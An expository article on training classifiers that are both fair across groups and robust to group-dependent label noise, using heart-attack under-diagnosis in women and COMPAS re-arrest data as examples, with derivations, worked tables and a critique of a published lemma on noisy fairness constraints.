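# Training fair models that are also robust to label noise: combining several objectives in one learning formulation

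## Fairness measures, label noise and the joint training problem

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as "heart attack" and "no heart attack", after training on labeled past cases. Fair classification methods aim to keep a classifier from treating social groups unequally, while methods for learning with noisy labels aim to train a good classifier from records in which some labels are wrong. The two problems interact when the wrong labels fall mostly on one group, because the errors then distort any fairness rule that relies on the labels. Since about 2019, researchers have been developing training methods that address both problems at once.

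### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle leaks into the blood. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, studied 504 women and 622 men who came to an Edinburgh hospital with a suspected heart attack or a related condition. The hospital's routine test used a threshold of 50 nanograms per litre for everyone. The researchers also ran a more sensitive test, with thresholds of 16 for women and 34 for men, because healthy men have about twice as much troponin as healthy women. Two cardiologists then reassessed every case. By the new standard, 111 women and 131 men had had a type 1 heart attack, the main kind. The routine test had identified 55 of these women and 117 of these men, with no false positives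 in either group.

The cardiologists' revised diagnosis is the clean label, meaning the correct one for the person, and the routine diagnosis is the observed label, the one a hospital database would hold. The noise rate is the probability that a person whose clean label is one class is recorded as the other. For clean positives it was 0.50 (56/111) among women and 0.11 (14/131) among men, and for clean negatives it was zero. Of the women whose heart attacks were missed, 25% died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 24% of the diagnosed women and 4% of the women without a heart attack.

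Those rates depend on which diagnosis counts as the clean one, and cardiologists disagree about that. Bima (2025) found in *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I* that a single threshold on a sensitive test was about equally accurate for both sexes. Shah and colleagues tried a single threshold of 26, which identified heart attacks in 80 women and 142 men. If those include everyone the routine test caught, the routine test missed 25 of each sex, which is 31% of the women's heart attacks and 18% of the men's. In a later trial of 48,282 patients, covered in TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, sensitive testing with separate thresholds raised type 1 diagnoses by 25% in women and 6% in men. By that standard, the older practice had missed roughly 20% and 6%. The size of the disparity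 varies considerably with the standard, but women's heart attacks are missed more often under each one.

### Training by minimising risk

Nearly all the methods start from empirical risk minimisation. Write $x$ for a person's features, $y$ for the clean label (+1 or −1), $z$ for the person's group and $f$ for the classifier. A loss function $\ell$ gives the cost of predicting $f(x)$ when the label is $y$. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, charges 1 for an error and nothing otherwise. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute, so training minimises the average over $n$ examples:

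$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The 0-1 loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based optimisers in practice minimise a smooth loss such as the logistic loss instead.

With real records, the observed label $\tilde y$ replaces $y$ in this formula. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls the result the disagreement rate, because it measures how often $f$ differs from the recorded labels rather than how often $f$ is wrong. A flexible model can reduce that rate to zero by memorising the errors. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite experiments in which deep networks fitted training sets with any proportion of corrupted labels and then did poorly on new data. They put the share of corrupted labels in real-world datasets at 8.0% to 38.5%.

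### Three measures of fairness

The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race. The usual fairness measures compare the model's rate of positive predictions in group $a$ with its rate in group $b$.

- Demographic parity asks for the same rate over everyone: $P(f(x)=+1\mid z=a)=P(f(x)=+1\mid z=b)$.
- Equal opportunity asks for the same rate among clean positives, the true positive rate (TPR): $P(f(x)=+1\mid y=+1,z=a)=P(f(x)=+1\mid y=+1,z=b)$.
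- Equalized odds asks for equal TPRs and also for the same rate among clean negatives, the false positive rate (FPR): $P(f(x)=+1\mid y=-1,z=a)=P(f(x)=+1\mid y=-1,z=b)$.

Suppose a model screens 100 men and 100 women for heart attacks, with these invented results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Clean positives | 40 | 20 |
| Clean positives the model flags | 32 | 12 |
| Clean negatives | 60 | 80 |
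| Clean negatives the model flags | 6 | 12 |
| Positive prediction rate | 38/100 = 0.38 | 24/100 = 0.24 |
| TPR | 32/40 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| FPR | 6/60 = 0.10 | 12/80 = 0.15 |

The fairness violation is the largest gap between groups in the chosen measure, and zero is perfect parity. Here it is 0.14 for demographic parity and 0.20 for equal opportunity. Equalized odds has two gaps, 0.20 and 0.05, so its violation is 0.20. Some papers, such as *Robust Loss and Penalty for Fair Machine Learning* (de Mello Canalli, 2024), average the two gaps instead, which gives 0.125 for the same model. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

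A perfect classifier would flag 40 men and 20 women. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds but violate demographic parity by 0.20. Enforcing demographic parity therefore reduces accuracy whenever the true rate of the condition differs between groups. But its formula contains no $y$, so wrong labels cannot distort its measurement. The other two measures condition on $y$, while the training data contain only $\tilde y$, so a constraint on the observed labels can enforce the wrong criterion.

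### Kinds of label noise

Models of label noise differ in what the chance of an error may depend on.

| Kind of noise | The chance of an error depends on | Rates to know, with two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | nothing | 1 |
| Class-dependent | the clean label | 2 |
| Group-dependent | the clean label and the group | 4 |
| Instance-dependent | the clean label and the person's features | a whole function of $x$ |

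Completely random label noise does little harm when the noise rate is below one half. Let $r$ be a classifier's true error rate and $\eta$ the noise rate. The classifier disagrees with an observed label when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong, so the disagreement rate is $r(1-\eta)+(1-r)\eta = \eta+(1-2\eta)r$. When $\eta < 1/2$, this rate rises with $r$, so the classifier that agrees best with the noisy labels also has the lowest error on clean labels. Diochnos uses this preserved ordering to explain why plain empirical risk minimisation still works here, provided the sample is large enough.

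The guarantee no longer holds when the noise rate differs between groups. Suppose group A has clean labels and group B has 30% of its positive labels and 30% of its negative labels flipped. An error on someone in A then adds 1 to the expected disagreement with the observed labels, while an error on someone in B adds only $1-2(0.3)=0.4$. Training without a fairness rule therefore gives mistakes on group B only 40% as much weight as mistakes on group A.

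The standard notation for group-dependent noise comes from Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*:

$$\epsilon_z^+=P(\tilde y=-1\mid y=+1,z),\qquad \epsilon_z^-=P(\tilde y=+1\mid y=-1,z)$$

A transition matrix lays these out, with a row for each clean class and a column for each observed class, positives first. For the Edinburgh patients, on the sex-specific standard:

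$$T_{\text{women}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.50\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{\text{men}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.89&0.11\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Wang and colleagues require $\epsilon_z^+ + \epsilon_z^- < 1$ in every group, so one of the two rates may exceed one half. If they sum to exactly 1, clean positives and clean negatives are equally likely to be recorded as positive, and the observed label carries no information about the clean label.

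The group-dependent model assumes that people in the same group and class are equally likely to be mislabeled. In the Edinburgh data, the women the routine test missed had troponin between 17 and 49. For a classifier that uses troponin, the noise is therefore instance-dependent, and the miss rate of 0.50 is an average over women with very different chances of being missed. Shah and colleagues also found that the missed patients resembled the diagnosed ones in clinical characteristics and heart tracings, so the group-dependent model is a reasonable approximation for a classifier that uses only those features. Most of the methods that Song and colleagues surveyed do not address instance-dependent noise because it is hard to model. A person's recorded group can also be wrong, and handling those errors requires separate methods.

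Many papers sort label noise into "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random", but they define these terms differently. De Mello Canalli calls noise that depends on a person's features, including group membership, "not at random", while Diochnos calls it "at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses.

### Wrong records and unjust facts

So far the record has been wrong about a fact. Criminal justice data are harder, because it is often unclear whether the record is wrong. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that Florida's courts have used, predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Nobody observes offences directly, so developers train and test such tools on re-arrest. The chance that an offence leads to an arrest differs by race: *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021))

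 reports this even for violent crime, and the evidence is stronger for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop. Wang and colleagues cite figures for some US states in which Black men entered prison on drug charges at twenty to fifty times the rate of white men, although people of all races use and sell drugs at similar rates. To that extent re-arrest is a noisy label for re-offence, with group-dependent noise.

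Police practice may not explain the whole gap in arrests, though. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) gives differences in enforcement and in involvement in crime as possible causes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) puts the gap in recorded recidivism between otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data at 12.42% to 19.01%, and treats biased arrests as the likely but unproven cause. Any part of the gap that comes from real differences in offending, produced by poverty or segregation for instance, is recorded correctly, even though those differences are unjust.

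De Mello Canalli distinguishes noise, which corrupts the observed value but not the true one, from unfairness, which affects the social reality that produces the true value. Data recorded without error can therefore still be unfair. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated data in which the recorded outcomes mismeasured the true ones. Accuracy on the true outcome fell steadily as the mismeasurement grew, and most methods that adjust a trained model's predictions failed to meet any group fairness criterion. The only two repairs that worked were enforcing demographic parity and leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model. Neither uses the outcome labels, and both benefited from features that the simulation kept free of bias.

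A noise correction estimates what a better measurement would have shown, and somebody can check it by making that measurement, as the Edinburgh cardiologists did. This check isn't available when a label correctly records an unjust outcome, such as a woman's default on a loan because her employer underpaid her. If a correction counts some defaults like hers as repayments, the model is trained for a world with fair wages but used in this one, where the next borrower in her position may well default too and end up worse off. There can still be a good case for the correction. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a framework that models label bias and historical bias as separate mechanisms, argues that people who have suffered discrimination should get more opportunities despite their lower incomes. That is a policy argument, which an estimate of a noise rate cannot provide. De Mello Canalli's own method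 adapts noise correction by analogy, with an unobserved "fair class" in place of the clean label.

### The joint problem

Until about 2020, robust training and fair training were largely separate fields. *Machine Learning Robustness, Fairness, and their Convergence* (2021), a tutorial at the KDD data-mining conference, describes two communities, one working mostly on noisy images and the other on biased tabular data. According to *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), research on fair training assumed clean data, while research on robust training pursued overall accuracy without regard to differences between groups.

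Joining them takes two replacements. A noise-corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ uses the observed label but equals, on average over the label errors, the ordinary loss on the clean label. A surrogate constraint uses $\tilde F_z(f)$, an estimate from observed labels of the clean-label rate that matters for group $z$, such as its TPR. Wang and colleagues then cap the violation at a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|\tilde F_z(f)-\tilde F_{z'}(f)\big|\le\delta\ \text{ for all groups } z,z'$$

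The other basic form moves the violation into the objective and gives it a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)+\lambda\,\max_{z,z'}\big|\tilde F_z(f)-\tilde F_{z'}(f)\big|$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is easier to interpret than the weight $\lambda$. With $\delta=0.05$, the screening model in the table above would have to shrink its TPR gap from 0.20 to 0.05, regardless of the effect on the loss. The weight instead sets how much extra loss is acceptable for a given reduction in the violation. At $\lambda=0.5$, a cut of 0.10 in the violation justifies up to 0.05 of extra average loss. Users can't know in advance what violation a given $\lambda$ will produce, so they have to try several values. For convex problems, the two forms give the same solutions, with each $\delta$ matching some $\lambda$, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

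Either way, the violation needs a smooth substitute, because a gap between counts has no useful gradient. One early choice for demographic parity was the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. It suits linear models but does not extend easily to deep networks.

These formulas involve trade-offs among three quantities: accuracy on clean labels, the fairness violation on clean labels, and noise tolerance, meaning how little the other two deteriorate as more observed labels become wrong. Discarding suspicious examples can improve overall accuracy but remove most of a small group's data. Tightening $\delta$ can reduce accuracy. When no model is best on all three counts, the designer has to choose a point on a Pareto front, the set of models that cannot improve on one count without getting worse on another. Because ordinary training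 data lack the clean labels needed to measure accuracy and the violation, experimenters usually start from a dataset whose labels they are willing to trust, flip some of them at chosen rates, train on the result and test against the original labels.

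## What label noise does to a fairness constraint

Label noise always affects the loss, but whether it also affects the fairness constraint depends on the fairness measure. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that demographic parity uses no labels. Wrong labels can therefore do harm under it only by teaching the model the wrong risks. If a hospital has missed half of the heart attacks among women, the model learns to underestimate women's risk. Demographic parity then requires the model to flag men and women at the same rate, so the error can lower the men's rate too. The model can satisfy the constraint exactly and still flag too few people of both sexes.

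Equal opportunity and equalized odds do use the labels, so noise can distort the constraint as well as the loss.

### Which criteria hold up

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2023) worked out which fairness criteria are robust to which errors. They model a firm that accepts people whose scores clear a threshold, set separately for each of two groups. The firm gains from each qualified person it accepts and loses on each unqualified one. An earlier decision-maker produced the labels and recognised each qualified member of the disadvantaged group only with probability $\beta$. The firm uses these labels to set its thresholds, subject to a fairness criterion, and then applies the thresholds to the real population.

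Thresholds that equalise acceptance rates or TPRs on the biased records also equalise them in reality, but thresholds that equalise FPRs do not. This is because the earlier decision-maker's errors affect qualified people at random. Those recorded as qualified are therefore a random sample of all qualified people, so their scores have the right distribution and any threshold gives the right TPR. The people recorded as unqualified, however, include some qualified people, who tend to score higher, and this inflates the observed FPR. Liao and Naghizadeh also analysed the opposite error, in which the decision-maker records unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified. In that case, thresholds that equalise FPRs on the records also do so in reality, but thresholds that equalise TPRs generally do not. Demographic parity is preserved under both types of error.

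Saying that a fairness constraint "survives" label noise means only that the two groups end up equal. When the earlier decision-maker has overlooked qualified people in the disadvantaged group, the firm raises the thresholds for both groups, turns away people it should have accepted, and earns less. If few members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, a small amount of this labeling error moves that group's threshold more under demographic parity than under equal TPRs. So demographic parity may lead to worse decisions than equal TPRs, even though label errors cannot distort it.

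The experiments mostly match the theory. On a dataset of FICO credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers by up to half. The gaps in acceptance rate and TPR stayed small, while the FPR gap under an equal-FPR rule grew from below 0.01 to about 0.04. With no fairness rule, the firm stopped lending to Black borrowers at fairly low error rates, but it kept lending to them under every fairness rule. They also flipped labels in Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and in a German credit dataset. The results followed the predicted pattern, except that equal TPRs held up in the German data even when the errors turned unqualified people over 30 into qualified ones. There were few such people to mislabel (15.2% of the records, against 43.7% for qualified people over 30), and both groups' TPRs were already close to 1.

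### From clean rates to observed rates

A short derivation explains all of these results and gives the size of the distortion. Assume group-dependent noise, so that errors fall at random within each group and clean class. For group $z$, define

$$a_z=P(y=-1\mid\tilde y=+1,z),\qquad b_z=P(y=+1\mid\tilde y=-1,z)$$

Here $a_z$ is the share of recorded positives who are really negative, and $b_z$ is the share of recorded negatives who are really positive. The noise rates $\epsilon_z^+$ and $\epsilon_z^-$ run in the other direction, from the clean label to the observed one, so converting them takes Bayes' rule. Let $\pi_z$ be the group's base rate, meaning its share of clean positives. The share on record as positive is $\tilde\pi_z=(1-\epsilon_z^+)\pi_z+\epsilon_z^-(1-\pi_z)$, and

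$$a_z=\frac{\epsilon_z^-(1-\pi_z)}{\tilde\pi_z},\qquad b_z=\frac{\epsilon_z^+\,\pi_z}{1-\tilde\pi_z}$$

The observed TPR is the model's flagging rate among recorded positives. A fraction $1-a_z$ of them are clean positives, whom the model flags at the rate $\text{TPR}_z$. The rest are clean negatives, whom it flags at the rate $\text{FPR}_z$. Because the errors are random, these rates apply to the mislabeled people as well. The same reasoning works for the recorded negatives, so

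$$\widetilde{\text{TPR}}_z=(1-a_z)\,\text{TPR}_z+a_z\,\text{FPR}_z,\qquad \widetilde{\text{FPR}}_z=b_z\,\text{TPR}_z+(1-b_z)\,\text{FPR}_z$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove an equivalent result, which they credit to earlier work by Scott and others. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\widetilde{\text{TPR}}_z-\widetilde{\text{FPR}}_z=(1-a_z-b_z)(\text{TPR}_z-\text{FPR}_z)$$

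Label noise pulls a group's observed true positive and false positive rates together, so the model looks worse at telling positives from negatives than it is. If the noise differs between groups, the model looks worse by a different amount for each group.

Suppose that half the people in each group are clean positives, that group A's labels are all correct, and that 30% of group B's labels are wrong in each class. Then $a$ and $b$ are both 0 in A and both 0.3 in B. Two models show what can go wrong:

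| | Clean TPR / FPR in A | Clean TPR / FPR in B | Observed in A | Observed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.62 / 0.38 |
| Model 2 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.38 |

Measured on the observed labels, Model 1 violates equalized odds by 18 points and Model 2 satisfies it exactly. On the true labels, these results are reversed. A trainer who enforces equalized odds on the observed labels will therefore reject Model 1 and accept Model 2, even though Model 2 is worse for group A and no better for group B.

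Even a classifier with the lowest possible error can fail a fairness constraint when the labels are noisy. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) considers this Bayes-optimal classifier when 40% of the majority's labels are wrong and the minority has a different noise rate. Its observed true positive rate is 0.6 in the majority and a different value in the minority, so it fails equalized odds on the recorded labels. In the paper's experiments, the larger the gap between the two noise rates, the more the model trained under equalized odds differed from the Bayes-optimal one for the minority.

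The base rate matters as much as the noise rate. If the noise stays at 30% but only 20% of a group are clean positives, mislabeled negatives outnumber correctly labeled positives by 24 to 14 in every hundred people, so $a=0.63$. A model with a clean TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.20 has an observed TPR of 0.42 in this group, compared with 0.62 in a balanced group with the same noise.

The formulas also explain which criterion fails under which error:

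| Errors in a group's records | $a$ | $b$ | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal FPRs | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clean positives recorded as negative | 0 | above 0 | sound | sound | distorted | distorted |
| Only clean negatives recorded as positive | above 0 | 0 | sound | distorted | sound | distorted |
| Both | above 0 | above 0 | sound | distorted | distorted | distorted |

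The Edinburgh heart attack records belong in the top row, since the routine test missed cases but produced no false positives. Of the 449 women it cleared, 56 had had a heart attack, so $b=0.125$. Of the 505 men it cleared, 14 had, so $b=0.028$. A model that flags 80% of heart attacks and 10% of other cases in both sexes would have an observed TPR of 0.80 for both, but an observed FPR of 0.19 for women and 0.12 for men. An auditor using the hospital's database would wrongly find a 7-point FPR bias against women.

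Within a single group, label noise doesn't change which model has the lowest balanced error, the average of the FPR and the false negative rate. Menon and colleagues show that the observed balanced error is $(1-a-b)$ times its clean value plus the constant $(a+b)/2$. This doesn't help a fairness constraint, which compares groups, because $a$ and $b$ usually differ between them.

### Three theorems and a faulty lemma

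The best-known statement of the danger comes from Wang and colleagues, who prove three theorems about fairness constraints on noisy labels. Their proofs rely on this formula, which they call Lemma 1:

$$\text{TPR}_z=(1-\epsilon_z^+)\,\widetilde{\text{TPR}}_z+\epsilon_z^+\,\widetilde{\text{FPR}}_z,\qquad \text{FPR}_z=\epsilon_z^-\,\widetilde{\text{TPR}}_z+(1-\epsilon_z^-)\,\widetilde{\text{FPR}}_z$$

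The paper presents Lemma 1 as an extension of Menon and colleagues' result, which expresses the observed rates as mixtures of the clean ones. But Lemma 1 expresses the clean rates as mixtures of the observed ones.

A perfect classifier is enough to break it. With balanced classes and 30% noise in each, a perfect classifier has an observed TPR of 0.70 and an observed FPR of 0.30. Lemma 1 then gives a clean TPR of $0.7\times0.70+0.3\times0.30=0.58$, when the truth is 1. The correct inversion divides where the lemma averages:

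$$\text{TPR}_z=\frac{(1-b_z)\,\widetilde{\text{TPR}}_z-a_z\,\widetilde{\text{FPR}}_z}{1-a_z-b_z}=\frac{0.7\times0.70-0.3\times0.30}{0.4}=1$$

The mistake is the proof's assumption that, once the observed label is known, the clean label carries no further information about the prediction. Wang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the model has trained only on observed labels. But the model predicts from a person's features, which carry information about the clean label. Among people recorded as positive, any decent classifier flags the clean positives more often than the clean negatives. The assumption therefore fails for new people, who are the ones that matter. It does hold for a model that has memorised its training labels and is measured on those same examples, because each prediction repeats the observed label.

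No later paper seems to have corrected the lemma, and Wang and colleagues also base their corrected fairness constraint on it. The theorems hold up better than the lemma, but each needs a repair.

Theorem 1 states that if two populations are identical except that one has clean labels and the other has symmetric label noise, any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on those labels has a TPR equal to its FPR. Such a classifier is useless because it flags sick and healthy people at the same rate. The theorem holds if the classifier is group-blind, meaning that it applies one rule to everybody, as Wang and colleagues assume in their proof. A group-blind classifier has the same clean TPR and FPR in both populations, so equality on the recorded labels requires $\text{TPR}=(1-a)\text{TPR}+a\,\text{FPR}$, where $a$ is the fraction of recorded positives in the noisy population that are actually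 negative. This reduces to $a(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})=0$, and since $a$ is positive, the two rates must be equal. Allowing a tolerance $\delta$ helps only a little. With $\delta=0.02$ and $a=0.3$, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most $0.02/0.3$, or about 7 points.

A classifier that may treat the groups differently can meet the constraint by wrongly rejecting people in group A. In the balanced example, where the groups are of equal size and the features separate the classes perfectly, classifying group B perfectly gives it an observed TPR of 0.70. The solution that agrees best with the recorded labels classifies group B perfectly and rejects 30% of the correctly labeled positives in group A, so that group A's TPR is also 0.70.

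Wang and colleagues illustrate the group-blind case with a small invented dataset in which 70% of group B's negatives are recorded as positive. They describe a classifier that accepts half of each group, more or less arbitrarily, as optimal. It isn't, because accepting everybody also satisfies the constraint and disagrees with only 110 of the recorded labels instead of 250. Their point still holds, since accepting everybody is just as uninformative. Their other example is sounder. A quarter of group B's labels are wrong, and a classifier that fits the recorded labels as well as any other the constraint allows has a TPR of 50% in both groups on those labels. On the clean labels, its TPR is 50% for A and 67% for B.

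Theorem 2 states that if the noise rates are the same in every group, equalized odds on the observed labels guarantees equal clean TPRs, so nobody needs to know the rates. The guarantee also requires equal base rates. Suppose both groups have 30% noise in each class, but half of one group and a fifth of the other are clean positives. A model could have a clean TPR of 0.54 and FPR of 0.14 in the first group, and 0.80 and 0.20 in the second. Its observed TPR and FPR would then be about 0.42 and 0.26 in both groups, so it would pass a check of equalized odds on the observed labels despite a 26-point gap in clean TPR. Base rates differ between groups in most fairness datasets, so this is a serious restriction.

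**Theorem 3** covers noise rates that differ between groups. If a model satisfies equalized odds on the observed labels, the theorem puts the clean TPR gap at $|\widetilde{\text{TPR}}-\widetilde{\text{FPR}}|\cdot|\epsilon_z^+-\epsilon_{z'}^+|$. The correct expression is

$$|\text{TPR}_z-\text{TPR}_{z'}|=\big|\widetilde{\text{TPR}}-\widetilde{\text{FPR}}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{a_z}{1-a_z-b_z}-\frac{a_{z'}}{1-a_{z'}-b_{z'}}\right|$$

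For Model 2 above, the published formula gives $0.24\times0.3$, a gap of 7 points. The correct formula gives $0.24\times0.75$, which matches the actual gap of 18 points. Lemma 1 also gets the direction wrong, putting group B's TPR at 0.55, 7 points behind group A's, when it is really 18 points ahead. Anyone relying on the lemma would compensate group B, which already has the higher TPR.

The published formula also attributes the TPR gap to the wrong errors. It makes the gap depend on $\epsilon^+$, the rate at which clean positives are recorded as negative, but these errors distort the observed TPR only if some clean negatives are also recorded as positive. In the Edinburgh data, where $\epsilon^+$ is 0.50 for women and 0.11 for men, the published formula predicts a large violation of equal opportunity, while the correct formula predicts none.

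The main point of Theorem 3 still holds. When noise rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies equalized odds on the observed labels almost always violates it on the clean ones. There are coincidental exceptions when base rates differ too. For example, a balanced group with 30% noise in each class has the same $a$ and $b$ as a group with 42% clean positives, where half of the positives are recorded as negative and about 16% of the negatives as positive. Wang and colleagues are also right that the hidden violation grows as the model fits the noisy labels better, because the correct gap is also proportional to $|\widetilde{\text{TPR}}-\widetilde{\text{FPR}}|$.

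### The Adult case study

To see whether Theorem 1 matters in practice, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in each class of the Adult training data, left the men's labels alone, and trained one model without a fairness constraint and one with equal TPRs enforced. They tested both against the original labels:

| | Women, no constraint | Women, equal TPRs | Men, no constraint | Men, equal TPRs |
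|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 97.12% | 96.44% | 92.40% | 98.26% |
| FPR | 53.35% | 78.11% | 46.81% | 84.32% |
| Accuracy | 91.62% | 88.32% | 80.39% | 72.97% |

The constraint reduced the TPR gap from 4.7 points to 1.8. But it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for men, although all their labels were correct, and by 3.3 points for women.

These figures are consistent only if about 89% of the women and 69% of the men are positives, so "positive" must mean the lower income bracket. On that reading, the fair model is very poor. It recognises 16% of the higher-earning men, compared with 53% for the unconstrained model, and its accuracy for women is slightly below the 89% that labelling every woman a low earner would give.

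Whether Theorem 1 explains the collapse is less clear. The theorem assumes identical groups, and the two sexes have very different base rates here. Because so few women in the data are clean negatives, only about 5% of the women recorded as positive are mislabeled, compared with 30% in the balanced example. That shifts the unconstrained model's observed TPR for women by about 2 points, too little to force a model to become nearly useless. The high starting TPRs, both already above 92%, probably contributed too. Raising the men's TPR to 98% means calling nearly everybody positive, which raises the FPR whether or not the labels are clean. The case study includes no model trained with the same constraint on clean labels, so we cannot tell how much of the damage comes from the constraint and how much from the noise.

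In another experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained models under equalized odds, which is stricter than equal opportunity, with different amounts of noise in the women's labels. With clean labels, the model was 83.76% accurate and its fairness violation was 0.47%. With 30% noise, accuracy was 81.36% and the violation was 7.23%. The same noise lowered overall accuracy by 2.4 points here, whereas in the case study the constrained model was about 6 points less accurate overall than the unconstrained one (two-thirds of the people in Adult are men). The damage to fairness is the more consistent finding. At noise levels from 10% to 40%, the violation was between 3.8% and 7.2%, at least eight times the violation with clean labels, though it did not rise steadily with the noise.

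### When the errors are not random

Everything so far assumes that label errors occur at random within each group and class. When the only errors are missed positives, equal opportunity is protected only if this assumption holds. Suppose that, among the Edinburgh patients, a model flags 80% of the heart attacks that the routine test caught, in both sexes, but only 50% of those it missed, because the missed cases look milder. (The flagging rates are invented and the patient counts are real.) The observed TPR is 0.80 for both sexes. The clean TPR is 0.65 for women and 0.77 for men, because the test missed half of the women's heart attacks and a tenth of the men's. Equal opportunity therefore appears to hold exactly on the observed labels, despite a 12-point gap in clean TPR.

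*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* examines criminal justice tools without treating label errors as random. It assumes some number of "hidden recidivists", white defendants who reoffended without being arrested, and calculates the best and worst cases over every way of distributing them among the risk scores. For simplicity, the main analysis treats Black defendants' arrest records as accurate, so the hidden recidivists represent the extra offending that police miss among white defendants.

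In the COMPAS data, the tool's false positive rate is higher for Black defendants and its false negative rate is higher for white defendants. Some defenders of the tool attribute this to different re-offending rates in the two groups. The paper tests this explanation by assuming that white defendants re-offend as often as Black defendants, which would mean that 12% of all white defendants re-offended without being caught. For most ways of dividing these hidden recidivists between flagged and unflagged defendants, the gaps in error rates are wider than the recorded ones. The false negative gap narrows only if the tool is more likely to flag a hidden recidivist than one whom the police caught, which seems unlikely.

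Assuming so little leads to wide bounds. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen re-offender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-re-offender. The recorded AUC is about 0.69 for both groups. If 5% of white defendants are hidden recidivists, the AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and if 12% are, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. At 0.51, the tool would be barely better than chance.

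Calibration is even more fragile. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score re-offend at the same rate regardless of group, and COMPAS's defenders relied on this property. COMPAS passes a standard test of calibration on the arrest records. It would fail if 20 re-offenders were missing from those records, all at score level 8 out of 10, or if 30 were missing with no more than a tenth of the re-offenders hidden at any score level. Noise can create an apparent bias just as easily. A risk score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, and the discrepancy was highly statistically significant. It would disappear if 6.9% of the white re-offenders, distributed suitably across the scores, had escaped re-arrest.

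Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, added errors to training labels and to test labels. Both kinds of error changed the measured disparities between groups, including disparities in calibration, and minority groups were affected most. The effect persisted in models trained with algorithms designed to tolerate label noise.

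## Correcting the loss and the constraint when noise rates are known

If we know how often each group's labels are wrong in each direction, we can correct for the errors on average without identifying the wrong labels. A hospital could estimate these rates by rechecking a sample of its records, as the Edinburgh cardiologists did. The loss and the constraint need separate corrections.

### A loss that is right on average

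For one person and one prediction, write $\ell_+$ for the ordinary loss if the label is positive and $\ell_-$ for the loss if it is negative. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced these with two new charges, $\tilde\ell_+$ for an observed positive and $\tilde\ell_-$ for an observed negative. The new charges have to average out to the ordinary loss over the label errors. A clean positive keeps its label with probability $1-\epsilon^+$, and a clean negative keeps its label with probability $1-\epsilon^-$, which gives two equations:

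$$(1-\epsilon^+)\,\tilde\ell_+ + \epsilon^+\,\tilde\ell_- = \ell_+,\qquad \epsilon^-\,\tilde\ell_+ + (1-\epsilon^-)\,\tilde\ell_- = \ell_-$$

Solving them gives the surrogate loss:

$$\tilde\ell_+=\frac{(1-\epsilon^-)\,\ell_+-\epsilon^+\,\ell_-}{1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-},\qquad \tilde\ell_-=\frac{(1-\epsilon^+)\,\ell_--\epsilon^-\,\ell_+}{1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-}$$

Suppose 20% of clean positives and 10% of clean negatives are mislabeled, and a prediction has a loss of 0.3 if the person is positive and 1.2 if the person is negative. The surrogate loss is $(0.9\times0.3-0.2\times1.2)/0.7=0.04$ for an observed positive and $(0.8\times1.2-0.1\times0.3)/0.7=1.33$ for an observed negative. A clean positive is observed as positive 80% of the time and as negative 20% of the time, so its average surrogate loss is 0.3, which equals the loss on the clean label. The same calculation for a clean negative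 gives 1.2.

Because this holds for every person and every prediction, the expected surrogate loss over observed labels equals the expected ordinary loss over clean ones. Wang and colleagues apply the surrogate loss to group-dependent noise by using the noise rates of each person's group. This also fixes the weighting problem from the first section, where 30% noise in one group cut the weight of its errors to 40%. Wang and colleagues point out that a trainer can also choose between models on a held-out set with noisy labels.

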